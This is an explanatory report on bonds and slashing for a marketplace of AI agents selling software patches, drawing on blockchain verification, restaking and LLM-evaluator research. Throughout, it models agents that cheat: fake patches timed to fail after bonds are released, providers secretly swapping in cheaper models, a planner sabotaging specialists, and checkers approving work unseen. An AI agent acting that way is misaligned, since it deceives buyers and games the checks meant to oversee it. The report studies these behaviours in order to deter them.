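The marketplace can also use graduated bonds, which are smaller where there is less to gain. Tomašev and colleagues would require a bond only before tasks with serious consequences. The seller would forfeit it to the harmed party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. They do not say how large the bond should be. Requiring such a finding should reduce false slashes, but it would also let more cheats keep their bonds, so the amount needed depends partly on the overseer's standard of proof. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, ERC-8004 is similarly designed to use ordinary feedback to check minor tasks and validators with money at stake to check more valuable ones.

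Lower bonds for established sellers are riskier. Suppose a seller with 150 open patches has to post only $200 on each. Faking all of them brings in $15,000 but raises the expected loss of bonds by only about $7,350. To deter this, a ban would have to cost the seller the remaining $7,650. At five sales a day, that is six to seven months of honest surplus, so the discount is safe only if the marketplace can keep the controller out for at least that long.

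Interest on the bond reduces its cost without weakening its effect. If a seller's capital costs 8% and the bond earns 5%, the net cost is 3%, the same as the surety's premium in the example above. The bond must be held in something safe and quick to sell, such as short-term government debt, because a bond lent out for a higher return may not be available when a test fails. Gatta and colleagues suggest using illiquid tokens to reduce the cost of a stake, but a token that is hard to sell is also worth less to the seller who loses it. If its value can halve during the 30 days, the seller must start with about $816 to be sure of having $408 at the end, which is already close to the most an honest seller would accept.

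A newcomer with little money could start with smaller jobs. For a $12 patch, with costs and gains one tenth of those for a $120 patch, the required bond is about $41. If the marketplace holds back the $12 payment until the tests finish, the seller needs to add only about $29. It can then save its earnings towards the bond for a $120 patch. The required bond should depend on the size of the job and not on the account's age, which a controller can reset by opening a new account.

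## Choosing the downstream checks that can trigger slashing

The marketplace's choice of check determines the chance of catching a fake (p), the chance of slashing an honest seller (f) and how long a bond stays locked. With the earlier figures for profits and capital costs, a 30-day check can support a workable bond only if p is at least 11f + 6.6%. Even a check that caught every fake would be unusable if it led to slashing for more than about 8.5% of honest patches.

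### What each type of check can show

| Check | What a failure shows | What limits p | What causes false slashes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test | The patch breaks a stated requirement | Faults that no test covers | Faulty or unreliable tests | Minutes to weeks |
| Re-execution | The output did not come from the stated program and input | Bad work that the program really produced | Differences between machines | About as long as the job |
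| Random audit | The auditor found a fault | The share of jobs audited | Auditors' mistakes | Days |
| Replication | Other sellers got a different result | Shared mistakes or shared controllers | Jobs with several right answers | About as long as the job |
| Customer dispute | The buyer reports a fault | Buyers who notice nothing or don't complain | Buyers who want free work | Until the fault appears |
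| AI evaluator | A model judges the work to be poor | Faults that models miss | Models' misjudgements | Seconds to minutes |

A deterministic test should give the same result every time it runs on the same patch, so a seller who disputes a failure can rerun it. In practice, some tests fail occasionally because of timing or network problems. If a test fails 2% of sound patches at random, requiring three failures in a row cuts the false failure rate to less than one in 100,000, while a faulty patch will usually fail all three runs.

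Honest work can also fail a check because of its formatting. Sun and colleagues had eight language models compute document fingerprints with software tools. All 64 attempts got the right result from the tools, but only 55 final answers followed the required format. A marketplace that treated the other nine as fakes would have slashed the bonds on 14% of honest jobs. It should return badly formatted submissions for correction instead.

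Re-execution is useful when a seller might substitute a cheaper program for the one it promised. It is weak evidence that a patch is correct, because an agent can run exactly as promised and still write faulty code, which the second run may reproduce. It also takes about as much computation as the original job. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which proposes a market for running language models, points out that two honest runs can differ if the hardware differs. *VeriLLM* (2025) therefore accepts any output within a set distance of the others. Widening that distance reduces false slashes but lets more substitutions through.

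Random audits limit costs by checking only some of the work. Suppose an audit takes three days, costs $30, catches 90% of fakes and wrongly fails 0.5% of honest patches. If the marketplace audits one patch in ten, p is 9% and f is 0.05%. The smallest bond that deters a fake is about $1,117, but because it is locked for only three days, it costs an honest seller about $1.29 a patch, compared with $4.72 for the $408 bond under the 30-day tests. A seller with $1,117 could cover ten patches a month by reusing the money, but only two under the 30-day tests. The marketplace has to pick patches for audit at random after delivery, because sellers who knew which ones would be checked would fake only the others.

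Replication gives the same job to several sellers and compares the results. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018) proposes this for computations whose results a blockchain will use. If an attacker owns a sixth of the accounts, it fills both places on a two-seller job at most 2.8% of the time, and all three places on a three-seller job less than 0.5% of the time. But the attacker knows when it holds every place, and if it cheats only on those jobs, no other chosen seller will contradict it. The proposal relies on outside challengers to catch these cases. A marketplace that links identities can also refuse to give one controller two places on the same job.

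Sellers rarely write identical patches, so the marketplace would have to compare how the patches behave in tests. Each extra patch costs $110 to produce, so replication makes sense only for unusually important jobs.

### Why the bond stays locked until the check ends

The marketplace can't slash money it has already returned. If faults appear evenly over 30 days and the marketplace releases the $408 bond after 10 days, p falls from 25% to about 8%. The expected loss from a fake is then $34, well below the extra $100 it earns. A seller who knows the release date could avoid that loss by writing a patch that breaks on day 11.

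A complaint made before day 30 should keep the bond locked until the dispute and any appeal end. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could withdraw the money after hearing about the complaint. The marketplace should also set a final date for new complaints, because an honest seller can't work out the cost of a bond that might stay locked forever.

### Judgement by AI evaluators

Some work has no deterministic test, so a marketplace may ask language models to judge it. Sun and colleagues tested this on answers to 120 requests from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers rated by people. They chose 24 answers at each score from zero to four and counted threes and fours as acceptable, which left 72 below standard. Fourteen models rated the answers without seeing the human scores.

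The researchers then sent the verdicts of the 14 models and two committees through an escrow contract, once with a strict verdict format and once with a looser one, for a total of 3,840 settlements. The contract carried out every verdict correctly, so any bad payments came from the judging. The looser format turned 91 missing verdicts into 67 payments and 24 refunds, and 40 of those payments were for below-standard answers.

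One of the stricter models, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 below-standard answers but did not approve 19 of the 48 acceptable ones. If the marketplace slashed every seller whose work the model didn't approve, p would be about 74% and f about 40%, far above the 8.5% limit. Models may judge patches more accurately than general helpfulness, which is partly a matter of taste. An operator would need to measure that accuracy before relying on them.

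An inaccurate evaluator can still help choose which patches to test. If it flags 74% of fakes and 40% of honest patches, and a reliable test then fails 80% of the flagged fakes and 0.5% of the flagged honest patches, p is 59% and f is 0.2%. The marketplace avoids testing the other 60% of honest patches. This calculation assumes the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the test's.

Adding evaluators doesn't always help. A committee of Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, which approved an answer only if both models did, approved 17 of the 72 below-standard answers. Qwen alone approved 19, and Gemma rejected none of them. The committee approved two fewer only because Gemma failed to give those two a usable score. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, raised the number to 34 under majority voting, because any two approvals were enough. Requiring all three to approve lowered it to 13, but the committee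 also failed to approve more of the acceptable answers.

Requiring every evaluator to approve before the marketplace pays makes sense, but if every refusal counted as a fault, one mistaken evaluator could cause a false slash. The marketplace could instead slash only when all evaluators find a fault, and run further tests when they disagree. A missing verdict should never count as a fault.

Larger committees did no better in the experiment. Across all majority committees of one, three, five or seven local models, the median number of below-standard answers approved stayed at 44 or 45 out of 72. Five of the eight local models each approved more than half of the below-standard answers, so a majority vote would often repeat their error. The models may also have made the same mistakes, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

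Sun and colleagues analyse shared mistakes with a formula from survey statistics. If n evaluators are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent evaluators is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For nine evaluators with ρ = 0.3, this is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. Adding more evaluators cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, and it does not mean that nine evaluators always perform like a panel of 2.6.

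Correlated errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. If nine evaluators are each wrong 20% of the time and judge independently, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that on 30% of jobs all nine rely on the same source and are right or wrong together. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.3, and the majority is wrong about 7% of the time. Adding more evaluators can't bring that rate below 6%. Larger bonds would make evaluators' votes more expensive to buy, but wouldn't reduce the honest mistakes they share. Using evaluators with different models, tools and information would help more.

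### Keeping checkers at work when faults are rare

When a bond deters cheating, faulty work becomes rare and checkers have less incentive to look for it. If checking a patch costs $5 and finding a fault earns $100, checking pays only while more than 5% of patches are faulty. Below that rate, checkers earn more by approving everything unchecked, which makes cheating safe again.

Teutsch and Reitwiessner discuss the "verifier's dilemma" in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019). On Ethereum at the time, participants raced to add new transactions and had to verify one another's work without pay, so anyone who spent much time verifying fell behind.

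Their system, TrueBit, plants errors for checkers to find. On randomly chosen jobs, it pays the seller to submit a wrong answer and penalises a right one, and a checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. A share of the fees from every job funds the jackpots. Only the seller can be allowed to know which answers are deliberately wrong, or others could collect the jackpot without checking anything. The paper calls the jackpot's attraction the system's "Achilles' heel".

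If the patch marketplace planted a fault in one patch in 50 and paid $300 for each find, checking would be worthwhile, since the average reward of $6 a patch exceeds the $5 cost. It could instead pay $100 for a find and take $200 from a checker who misses a planted fault. Checking would still improve a checker's expected income by $6 a patch, but the marketplace would pay out only about $2. It would have to plant the faults in test copies so that no customer installs one. The results would also help it estimate p.

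The jackpot gives a checker a reason to claim several shares under different identities. According to *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), TrueBit prevents this by halving the total reward for each additional checker and dividing what remains equally. With n checkers and a jackpot of J, each gets J/(n × 2ⁿ⁻¹). A lone checker would receive all of a $1,000 jackpot, but would get only $500 in total by posing as two. If one other checker is present, a checker that poses as two reduces its own income from $250 to about $167.

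This rule works without knowing who controls each identity, but it also reduces pay when the checkers are independent. Five independent checkers would get only $12.50 each, so a checker can't predict whether the work will pay. Koch and Reitwießner regard this as the main drawback and would instead divide a steady fee among several randomly chosen sellers. The patch marketplace could pay one full share per controller and apply TrueBit's rule only to checkers whose controllers it can't identify.

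A penalty for wrong votes doesn't necessarily stop checkers from approving everything. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying auditors to check individual steps in a language model's reasoning. In its example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and has up to a 50% chance of losing 8 for an incorrect one. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time earns at least 3 units per vote on average. But if 80% of the steps are correct, which is within the paper's expected range, an auditor who approves everything without checking earns at least 4.

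They recognise the problem and suggest planting errors of varying difficulty. An honest auditor's approval rate should fall as the material gets harder, while someone who approves everything will have the same rate throughout. With their sample payments, honest auditing would earn as much as approving everything only if planted errors made up more than 12.5% of the steps or missing one carried a heavier penalty. Auditors must also submit a hash of each vote before anyone reveals theirs, so that nobody can copy the others.

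### Finding the agent responsible

When several agents contribute to a patch, a failed test doesn't show which one made the mistake. A planner might divide the job among three specialists, one to locate the bug, one to write the fix and one to update the rest of the program. Slashing all four would punish some of them for other agents' mistakes.

Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, calculates that if every agent gains one point when a job succeeds and loses one when it fails, an agent that never makes a mistake averages 1 − 2F points per job, where F is the chance that at least one of its partners fails. With three partners who each fail 21% of the time, F is just over 50%, so even a perfect agent's average score is negative. A market that assigns work by score would drive such agents out.

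SYLVA identifies the agent responsible by repeating individual steps. Each agent signs a receipt containing a hash of the input it received. If the customer rejects the result, at least three other agents repeat the disputed steps with the same inputs. In the patch example, the first specialist might have named the wrong file and the second might have changed that file as asked. Agents repeating the first step would name a different file, while those repeating the second would make much the same change, so the first specialist would be held responsible. SYLVA also checks a random 5% to 10% of steps without waiting for a complaint.

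Zhao tested the system on invoices that passed through four agents. The table compares it with a version that blamed everyone in the chain.

| | Simulated agents | Live language model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the market | 64 | 32 |
| False penalties with SYLVA | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| False penalties when everyone takes the blame | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Jobs completed with SYLVA | 83% | 97% |
| Jobs completed when everyone takes the blame | 14% | 96% |

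False blame caused a collapse only in the simulated market, where less accurate general-purpose agents could take over the specialists' work. In the live test, those agents almost always failed, so the specialists kept getting work despite the penalties. The benefit of random checks is uncertain. Removing most of the bad agents in the simulated market took 172 jobs with the checks and 384 without them, but the error ranges overlap, and the live test showed almost no difference.

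These results are weak evidence of how often replay would slash honest sellers in practice. In both tests, Zhao's program already had the right answer for each step and added errors at chosen rates, including false alarms 2% of the time. The 2% rate of false penalties therefore largely reflects the false-alarm rate Zhao chose. The customers' decisions were also simulated.

A separate trial on a test blockchain used real votes by other agents, but it had only 19 transactions and one slashing. Its contract slashes an agent only if at least two thirds of the agents repeating its work get the same result and that result conflicts with the original. This suits invoices, which have one correct total. For patches, the agents would have to vote on test results instead of comparing code.

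A majority can also be wrong. Zhao notes that after a tax rule changes, the first specialist to apply the new rule may lose a dispute because three others still use the old one. The patch marketplace would have the same problem if the other agents tested a patch against an outdated version of the program, so it should save the exact version and instructions that the seller received.

A planner could also sabotage its specialists by giving them bad instructions, so that they fail the check and lose their bonds. It might do this because it owns a competing specialist or hopes to collect the slashed money. SYLVA pays that money to the customer, not the planner. Replay should also clear specialists who followed their instructions. But if the planner and the customer have the same controller, the money still reaches the saboteur. The marketplace should check for a link between them before paying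 out a slashed bond.

The planner also needs a bond. Zhao's stated penalty for a planner at fault is a lower score when the system assigns work, which matters little to someone who can return under a new identity. The experiments included a careless planner that gave bad instructions 35% of the time, but the simulation identified those instructions directly. In the blockchain trial, the customer's own agent did the planning. Neither the experiments nor the trial tested whether replay can expose a planner that hides sabotage in ambiguous instructions.

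### Disputes and appeals

A buyer can also abuse the checks by complaining about a sound patch to get it free. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the expected value of a challenge as PB − F, where P is in effect the challenge's chance of success, B is the seller's bond and F is the fee for challenging. If a false complaint succeeds 2% of the time and brings the buyer both the $408 bond and the $120 refund, it is worth an average of $10.56 before the fee. A fee below $10.56 would therefore make it profitable to challenge every patch.

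A deposit discourages false complaints at less cost to honest buyers, who get it back if they win. In this example, about $11 is enough. If the marketplace paid the deposit to an honest seller after a failed complaint, it would also compensate them for the delay. Keeping a $408 bond locked for another 30 days costs the seller $2.68 in capital, or up to $10 in lost profit if it can't post a bond for its next patch. If buyers received only the refund, a deposit of about $2.50 would remove the profit from false complaints but might not deter a rival who wants to tie up the seller's money.

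If the buyer and seller disagree about what happened when a program ran, TrueBit can settle the dispute without repeating the whole computation. The seller publishes fingerprints of the program's state at several points, and the challenger identifies the first one that differs from its own. They repeat this between that point and the previous one until they reach a single step, which the blockchain can check with little computation. With ten checkpoints per round, they can find the disputed step among a billion in nine rounds. Whoever misses a deadline loses, so an honest seller can lose its bond if its server fails. The patch marketplace could use the same method when the two sides report different test results, as long as they ran the same program on the same input.

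Sellers also need a way to challenge an evaluator who rejects good work or gives no verdict. In Sun and colleagues' tests with document fingerprints, the escrow contract paid for only eight of 16 correct submissions when payment depended on the evaluator's decision, but for all 16 when sellers could run the checking program themselves. A seller whose patch fails should be able to request another run of the tests before losing its bond.

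Appeals can make an otherwise unusable check workable. Without appeals, no bond size worked when the tests failed 2% of honest patches. If appeals correct three quarters of those errors, the false-slash rate f falls to 0.5%. If they also mistakenly clear one in ten slashed fakes, the chance p of slashing a fake falls from 25% to 22.5%. The smallest bond that deters cheating is then about $455, which honest sellers can still afford.

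An appeal deposit can discourage guilty sellers from appealing. With a $455 bond and a 10% chance of success, a guilty seller will appeal unless the deposit exceeds about $51. An honest seller with a 75% chance of success would still risk a $60 deposit. If the seller has no spare cash, the marketplace could take the deposit from the seller's other bonds, which the seller would have to refill before taking new work.

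An appeal should use better evidence or more independent checkers, since the same evaluators will probably repeat their mistake. *VeriLLM* uses a larger second panel when someone disputes a rejection. Suppose 90% of the available checkers are honest, and honest checkers' results fall within the accepted tolerance 95% of the time. By the paper's formula, a panel of 19 is enough for a 99% chance of the right decision. If only 70% are honest, the panel needs 85. The formula assumes independent checkers, so a panel whose members all use the same model could be much less reliable than calculated.

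*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* also puts the first verifier's bond at risk if a later ruling overturns its decision. This gives verifiers a reason to examine cases carefully, but the penalties must cover wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. Sun and colleagues warn that evaluators who lose money only for wrongful approvals may start rejecting anything doubtful, which would leave honest sellers with more rejections to appeal.

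## Deciding how much to slash, and from which identities

Once a check establishes a fault, the marketplace has to decide how much of the bond to take and whether the controller's other identities should pay too. Suppose a controller runs 20 identities, each with one open patch and a bond of $200, which is less than the $408 needed to deter a single fake. It delivers a fake through one identity and honest patches through the rest. If the marketplace slashes only the identity responsible, the other $3,800 in bonds is not at risk, and the controller gains $100 against an expected loss of $50 (a 25% chance of losing $200).

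### Slashing all of a controller's identities

If a fault costs the controller all 20 bonds, one fake carries an expected loss of $1,000, ten times the gain. But the controller can lose no more for 20 fakes than for one, so if it cheats at all, it may do better to cheat with every identity. Doing so earns an extra $2,000. If the tests catch each fake independently, at least one will almost certainly fail and the controller will lose the full $4,000. But if all 20 fakes use the same trick and the tests catch either all or none, the expected loss is still $1,000, and the controller gains $1,000 on average.

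Honest controllers lose money on average under this rule. If each honest patch has a 0.5% chance of a false slash, the chance of at least one among 20 patches is 9.5%. The average loss is $382, or $19 a patch, nearly twice the $10 surplus. Posting the full $408 on every patch and slashing each bond separately costs $4.72 a patch, including the cost of capital.

When an agent is mistakenly linked to a group, its owner can lose money over a fault they had nothing to do with. If 5% of the links in a group of 20 are wrong, each slashing of the whole group takes about one innocent seller's bond. A thief who delivers a fake through one stolen agent exposes the agent's owner to a loss of $4,000 instead of $200, so a rival might steal an agent just to cause that loss. False complaints also become more valuable. If a buyer had a 2% chance of winning one and received all the slashed money plus a refund,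 the complaint would be worth about $82 before fees, compared with $10.56 when a single $408 bond was at stake.

The marketplace can hold the whole controller responsible without slashing all of its bonds. It could charge $408 for each faulty patch, taking the $200 bond of the identity that delivered it and the other $208 from the controller's remaining bonds. The controller would then expect to lose $102 per fake, slightly more than it gains, while false slashes would cost an honest seller about $2 a patch. An innocent seller wrongly linked to the controller could still lose up to $208 per fault, so the marketplace should collect from other identities only where it has strong evidence of common control.

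This arrangement cannot replace full bonds, because $4,000 covers only nine such penalties and the controller could still profit by faking all 20 patches with the same trick. If every open patch has its own $408 bond, the marketplace needs money from other identities only to cover a shortfall, such as an unpaid refund. It can still suspend new sales by all the controller's identities while it investigates. The marketplace could also let owners cap how much of their money each agent can commit to bonds per day, to limit the damage from a stolen agent.

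### Flat, proportional and full slashing

| Rule | Cost of one fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | A set amount, such as $408 | Too low for jobs where cheating earns more than usual |
| Proportional | A fixed share of the identity's current stake | Falls after each fault, and is low for an identity with little stake |
| Full | The identity's whole stake | One false finding takes everything, while stake under other names stays safe |

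Ethereum had to deal with the effect of size on penalties when it raised its limit on stake. Its validators, which check and add transactions, lock up its currency, ether (ETH), as stake. Before the Pectra upgrade in 2025, at most 32 ETH per validator counted as stake, and slashing immediately took a thirty-second of it, or 1 ETH. Pectra raised the limit to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, an operator with 2,048 ETH in one validator would have lost 64 ETH for one offence, while an operator with the same amount split evenly among 64 validators would have lost only 1 ETH if one of them offended.

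mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, therefore proposed an initial penalty that was fixed or rose more slowly than the balance. Under the current rules in Ethereum's *Beacon chain*, the initial penalty is still proportional, but at 1/4,096 of the balance. The two operators would lose 0.5 ETH and about 0.008 ETH, so the difference matters much less.

### Splitting a stake to protect part of it

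*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies the splitting of stake across identities in restaking, where operators use stake they have locked for one blockchain to back other services. An attack on a service succeeds if the attackers hold a large enough share of the stake behind it. Suppose an attack needs 100 ETH and the attacker has 200 ETH under one identity. Full slashing takes all 200. If the attacker first moves 100 ETH to a second identity that stays out of the attack, slashing takes only the 100 ETH used in the attack.

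A Type I attack uses only one of the attacker's identities, while a Type II attack uses more than one. A patch controller's attack is close to Type I if it cheats with one of its 20 identities, and close to Type II if it cheats with all 20.

One rule in the paper, marginal slashing, takes only the stake that the attack needed. This prevents Type I attacks, because an attacker gains nothing by hiding stake that the rule already exempts. But the rule gives the exemption to every identity, as the paper's example shows:

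1. Two services each have 3.5 units of stake behind them. An attack needs two thirds of that stake at the first service, or 2.33 units, and half at the second, or 1.75 units.
2. One attacker has 1.5 units behind both services. An accomplice supplies 1 unit at the first service, and another supplies 1 unit at the second.
3. The main attacker must therefore supply 1.33 units at the first service and 0.75 at the second. The rule takes the larger amount, 1.33, and exempts the remaining 0.17.
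4. If the attacker divides its stake into identities with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 units, the rule exempts 0.17 for each. They lose 0.33, 0.58 and 0.08, a total of 0.99.

The unrounded total is 1, so splitting saves a quarter of the penalty. Under the same formula, nine equal identities would lose nothing.

Another rule, multiplicative slashing, takes the same fraction of every attacker's stake at a service. The fraction is the stake required for the attack divided by the stake the attackers used, and anyone who attacks two services loses the higher of the two fractions. In the example, the main attacker loses 93% of its 1.5 units, or 1.40, however many identities it uses. It can reduce the loss to 1.36 by keeping 0.1 units out of the attack, but its share of the proceeds also falls. If each service yields 2 units, the attacker's profit drops from 1.00 to 0.97.

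For an attack on a single service, Chitra and colleagues prove that this rule removes the gain from both types of splitting, provided the attackers share the proceeds in proportion to the stake they use. In the abstract they claim that no slashing mechanism can prevent both types, but their theorem is narrower. It covers only rules with three properties:

- Splitting a stake among identities that behave alike doesn't change the total penalty.
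- After slashing, the attackers' remaining stake is no higher than the amount an attack needs.
- No identity loses more than its stake or receives money from the penalty.

According to the theorem, no rule with these properties removes the gain from both types for every combination of services, stakes and proceeds. A rule could still do so in a particular marketplace.

The proof also has a gap. According to the proof, an attacker that pays the higher of two slashing rates profits from withholding some stake if the proceeds from the other service are large enough. But in the paper's profit formula, larger proceeds make committing stake more attractive. The general result therefore needs a corrected proof, although the three-identity example doesn't depend on it.

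The patch marketplace avoids most of this problem because a fake patch doesn't require a minimum stake. If every open patch has its own $408 bond, which is forfeited when the patch is faulty, a controller risks $408 on each fake whether it uses one identity or 20.

### Partial slashing and repeated cheating

A penalty set as a percentage of the remaining stake shrinks with each fault. Suppose a seller with one patch open at a time posts a $2,040 stake, and the marketplace takes 20% for each fault. The first fault costs $408, which is enough to deter a fake. The second costs 20% of the remaining $1,632, or $326. The expected loss from another fake is now $82, less than the $100 gain. A seller who has lost part of its stake therefore has more reason to cheat.

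Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, analyse this problem for providers that run language models for customers. A provider can save an amount Δ on each job by secretly using a cheaper model. The protocol checks a job with probability c and, if it finds cheating, takes a share α of the provider's current stake. The usual security test for an initial stake S is cαS ≥ Δ. If S only just passes, a provider that cheats every time still comes out ahead. Making constant cheating unprofitable requires

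cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ)),

where δ is today's value of a dollar earned in the next round. It depends mainly on the chance that the provider will still be in business.

With checks on 1% of jobs and 20% slashing, the required stake is about 4% higher than the usual test gives when δ is 0.95, and about 20% higher when δ is 0.99. The researchers use values between 0.92 and 0.98 for rounds of one day. But they also estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. At those values, the required stake is 13% to 40% higher.

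Their claim that cheating could raise profits by 1.5% to 8.2% in three existing systems is less convincing. They seem to have taken a formula meant for stakes that barely pass the usual test and applied it to much larger stakes, at least 1,000 times the fee for a job. At the rates they give for EigenAI, one of the three systems, the expected penalty would be at least twice the fee, while cheating saves at most 40% of it, so by their own inequality constant cheating would lose money.

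Their proposed mechanism has three parts:

- **Adaptive audits:** The protocol checks a provider more often after suspicious signs, such as unusual outputs or response times, or disagreement with other providers.
- **Reputation-weighted slashing:** The share slashed rises with the estimated probability that the provider is a cheat. One proven case raises that estimate to 100%, and each clean audit lowers it.
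- **Delayed withdrawal:** Stake remains at risk after the provider asks to withdraw it, with the amount falling steadily to zero over 200 rounds in the sample settings.

The researchers compared the full mechanism with each part alone, using 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds. The table shows how much more two cheating strategies earned than honest work.

| Version | Cheat, then leave | Keep cheating during the withdrawal period |
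|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partial slashing | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Adaptive audits only | 18.2% | 20.1% |
| Reputation-weighted slashing only | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Delayed withdrawal only | 18.9% | 20.7% |
| All three | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Cheating at the most profitable constant rate yielded a gain of 6.2% under the full mechanism, compared with 9.4% under ordinary slashing and 12.1% under reputation-weighted slashing alone.

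Each part alone did worse than ordinary slashing, but the comparison was uneven because ordinary slashing took 50% of the stake for each fault, while the other versions started at 10%. The researchers chose that low rate to show the effect of the new parts. They didn't test the parts in pairs, so the results don't show whether all three are necessary.

The size of the basic penalty also mattered a great deal. With all three parts and a basic penalty of 20%, cheating and then leaving no longer clearly paid off. At 30%, it earned 8.8% less than honest work. At least 20% of jobs were checked in all these tests, far more than the 1% in the researchers' sample settings for real use.

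Full slashing worked much better against cheats, who earned at least 84% less profit than honest providers. The researchers still advise against it, because one false finding would take a provider's whole stake. This objection is weaker when each patch has a separate bond, since a false slash then takes only that bond.

Requiring sellers to refill their bonds before taking new work also keeps penalties from shrinking. Shang and colleagues' model doesn't include this option. In the earlier example, a seller that restored its stake to $2,040 would again face a $408 penalty for the next fault.

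Higher penalties for a bad record work only if the record follows the controller to any new identity. The paper instead sets a condition meant to make returning as a newcomer unprofitable. That condition can't be right as stated, because it requires more suspicion of newcomers when new identities are more expensive.

### Penalties that rise when many identities fail together

Ethereum has a way to charge a controller for cheating through many identities without finding out who owns them. A validator commits a slashable offence if it provably contradicts itself, for example by proposing two different blocks of transactions for the same position. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, it then pays the small initial penalty and, 18 days later, a correlation penalty of

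min(B, 3SB/T).

B is the validator's balance, S is the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total balance of all active validators. Each offender loses 3% of its balance if the offenders together hold 1% of all stake, and its whole balance if they hold a third or more.

Cosmos' *ADR 014 Proportional Slashing* (2019), a proposal for another family of blockchains, explains why the formula adds the offenders together. If the penalty rate depended only on a validator's own size, one with 10% of the stake could halve its rate by splitting into two. When the rate depends on the total stake at fault, both halves still pay the 10% rate if they fail together. Cosmos also proposes an S-shaped curve, which keeps penalties low for small totals and raises them steeply near the level that threatens the network. With a straight line, the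 rate for 30% of the stake would be only six times the rate for 5%, although the danger is far greater.

Someone could deliberately get slashed to increase other offenders' penalties. Cosmos expects this to be unattractive because the attacker pays the higher rate too. Ethereum's formula supports that expectation. Below the maximum penalty, an attacker with stake A adds 3AS/T to the losses of other offenders, where S is their total stake and T is the total stake of all active validators. The attacker's own correlation penalty is 3A(S + A)/T, which is always more than the losses it adds.

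The correlation penalty doesn't slash identities that behaved honestly, so a controller that cheats with one identity out of 20 loses nothing from the other 19. A controller could also keep its offences from being counted together by spacing them more than 18 days apart. Dealing with either case still requires evidence about who controls the identities.

The patch marketplace can't copy Ethereum's light penalty for isolated offences, because a single fake patch earns $100. It would need to charge at least $408 for an isolated fault and add a surcharge when many patches fail in the same way. If it required an $816 bond and took half for an isolated fault and all of it for a mass failure, an honest seller would pay $7.41 a patch in capital costs and isolated false slashes, leaving $2.59 of its surplus. The larger penalty would deter a controller from faking 150 patches with one trick if the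 tests had at least about a one-in-eight chance of catching it, compared with about one in four for $408 bonds.

### Honest sellers who share software

Identities with different controllers can fail together. For example, a fault in widely used software could affect many unrelated operators at once. According to eth2book.info, nearly all Ethereum slashings have happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines, probably to improve reliability.

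*EIP-7716*, a related draft proposal by dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), would increase the penalty for being offline by up to 256 times when many validators go offline together. It covers downtime, not slashing, and is meant to penalise large, uniform operations without identifying their owners. The researchers applied it to data from December 2025, when an outage affecting Prysm, a program for running validators, took up to 29.8% of all stake offline. Penalties would have been about 45 times as high as under the current rules, and an operator would have lost about 240 ETH for every 1% of total stake it ran, instead of a few ETH.

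The problem could be worse for AI agents, because many sellers use the same few models. Suppose an update to a popular coding model puts the same hidden fault into one patch from each of 300 sellers. If tests later find the fault in all 300 patches, the surcharge would cost these sellers an extra $122,400, although none of them cheated and they have no common controller.

Cosmos considers the pressure on unrelated operators a benefit because it encourages them to use different hosting companies and services. This makes sense if operators have good alternatives, but a freelancer may not be able to afford another model of the same quality. A participant in the forum discussion *[Proposal] [Draft] Proportional Slashing* also objected that higher penalties for large validators could favour well-funded companies, which can pay for more reliable equipment.

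Before adding the surcharge, the marketplace could check for a software fault by giving the original instructions to the model the sellers used and asking for several new patches. If the same fault keeps appearing, the model is a likely cause, and the marketplace could charge the ordinary penalty while pausing new sales of patches from that model. If the fault never appears, a deliberate trick is more likely, but the marketplace would still need other evidence that the sellers share a controller.

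### When one stake backs several promises

A seller can weaken any of these penalties by pledging the same money more than once. Suppose it uses one $408 bond in three marketplaces and gains $300 in total by delivering a fake in each. If the three sets of tests work independently, its expected loss is about $236. If all three fakes use the same trick and the tests catch all or none, the expected loss is only $102. The seller profits in both cases, although each marketplace's operator believes the bond is large enough.

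Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, analyse the same problem for investment pools that back several services. They compare unique stake, where each dollar backs one commitment, with shared collateral, where it can back several. If all commitments have the same slashing risk, the variance of the total claims is

α²q(1 − q)G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

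Here α is the share that a slashing takes, q is the chance of a slashing on any one commitment, and ρ is the correlation between slashings. G is the total amount pledged, counting reused money each time it is pledged. H measures how concentrated the pledges are and equals 1/3 for three equal commitments.

Dividing $408 equally among three commitments keeps G at $408. Pledging the full amount to each raises G to $1,224, which triples the expected claims and increases their variance ninefold. Adding commitments spreads the risk if the seller divides its money among them. But if the seller pledges the same money to each, simultaneous claims can exceed what it has, leaving some customers unpaid.

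In a simulation, four pools could back 12 commitments, and the limit on reuse was gradually relaxed. Where failures had the strongest common cause, rewards rose to 2.47 times their original level, but the average claim in the worst 1% of cases rose to 3.77 times its original level. The pools chose to pledge about four times their capital, even when the rules allowed 12 times. Competition also increased the risk. In a separate test with the same total capital, pledges rose from 3.9 units with one pool to 7.8 with four. A planner maximising the four pools' combined benefit would have chosen 6.4. The markets were artificial, so these figures illustrate the effect of reuse but don't estimate its size in practice.

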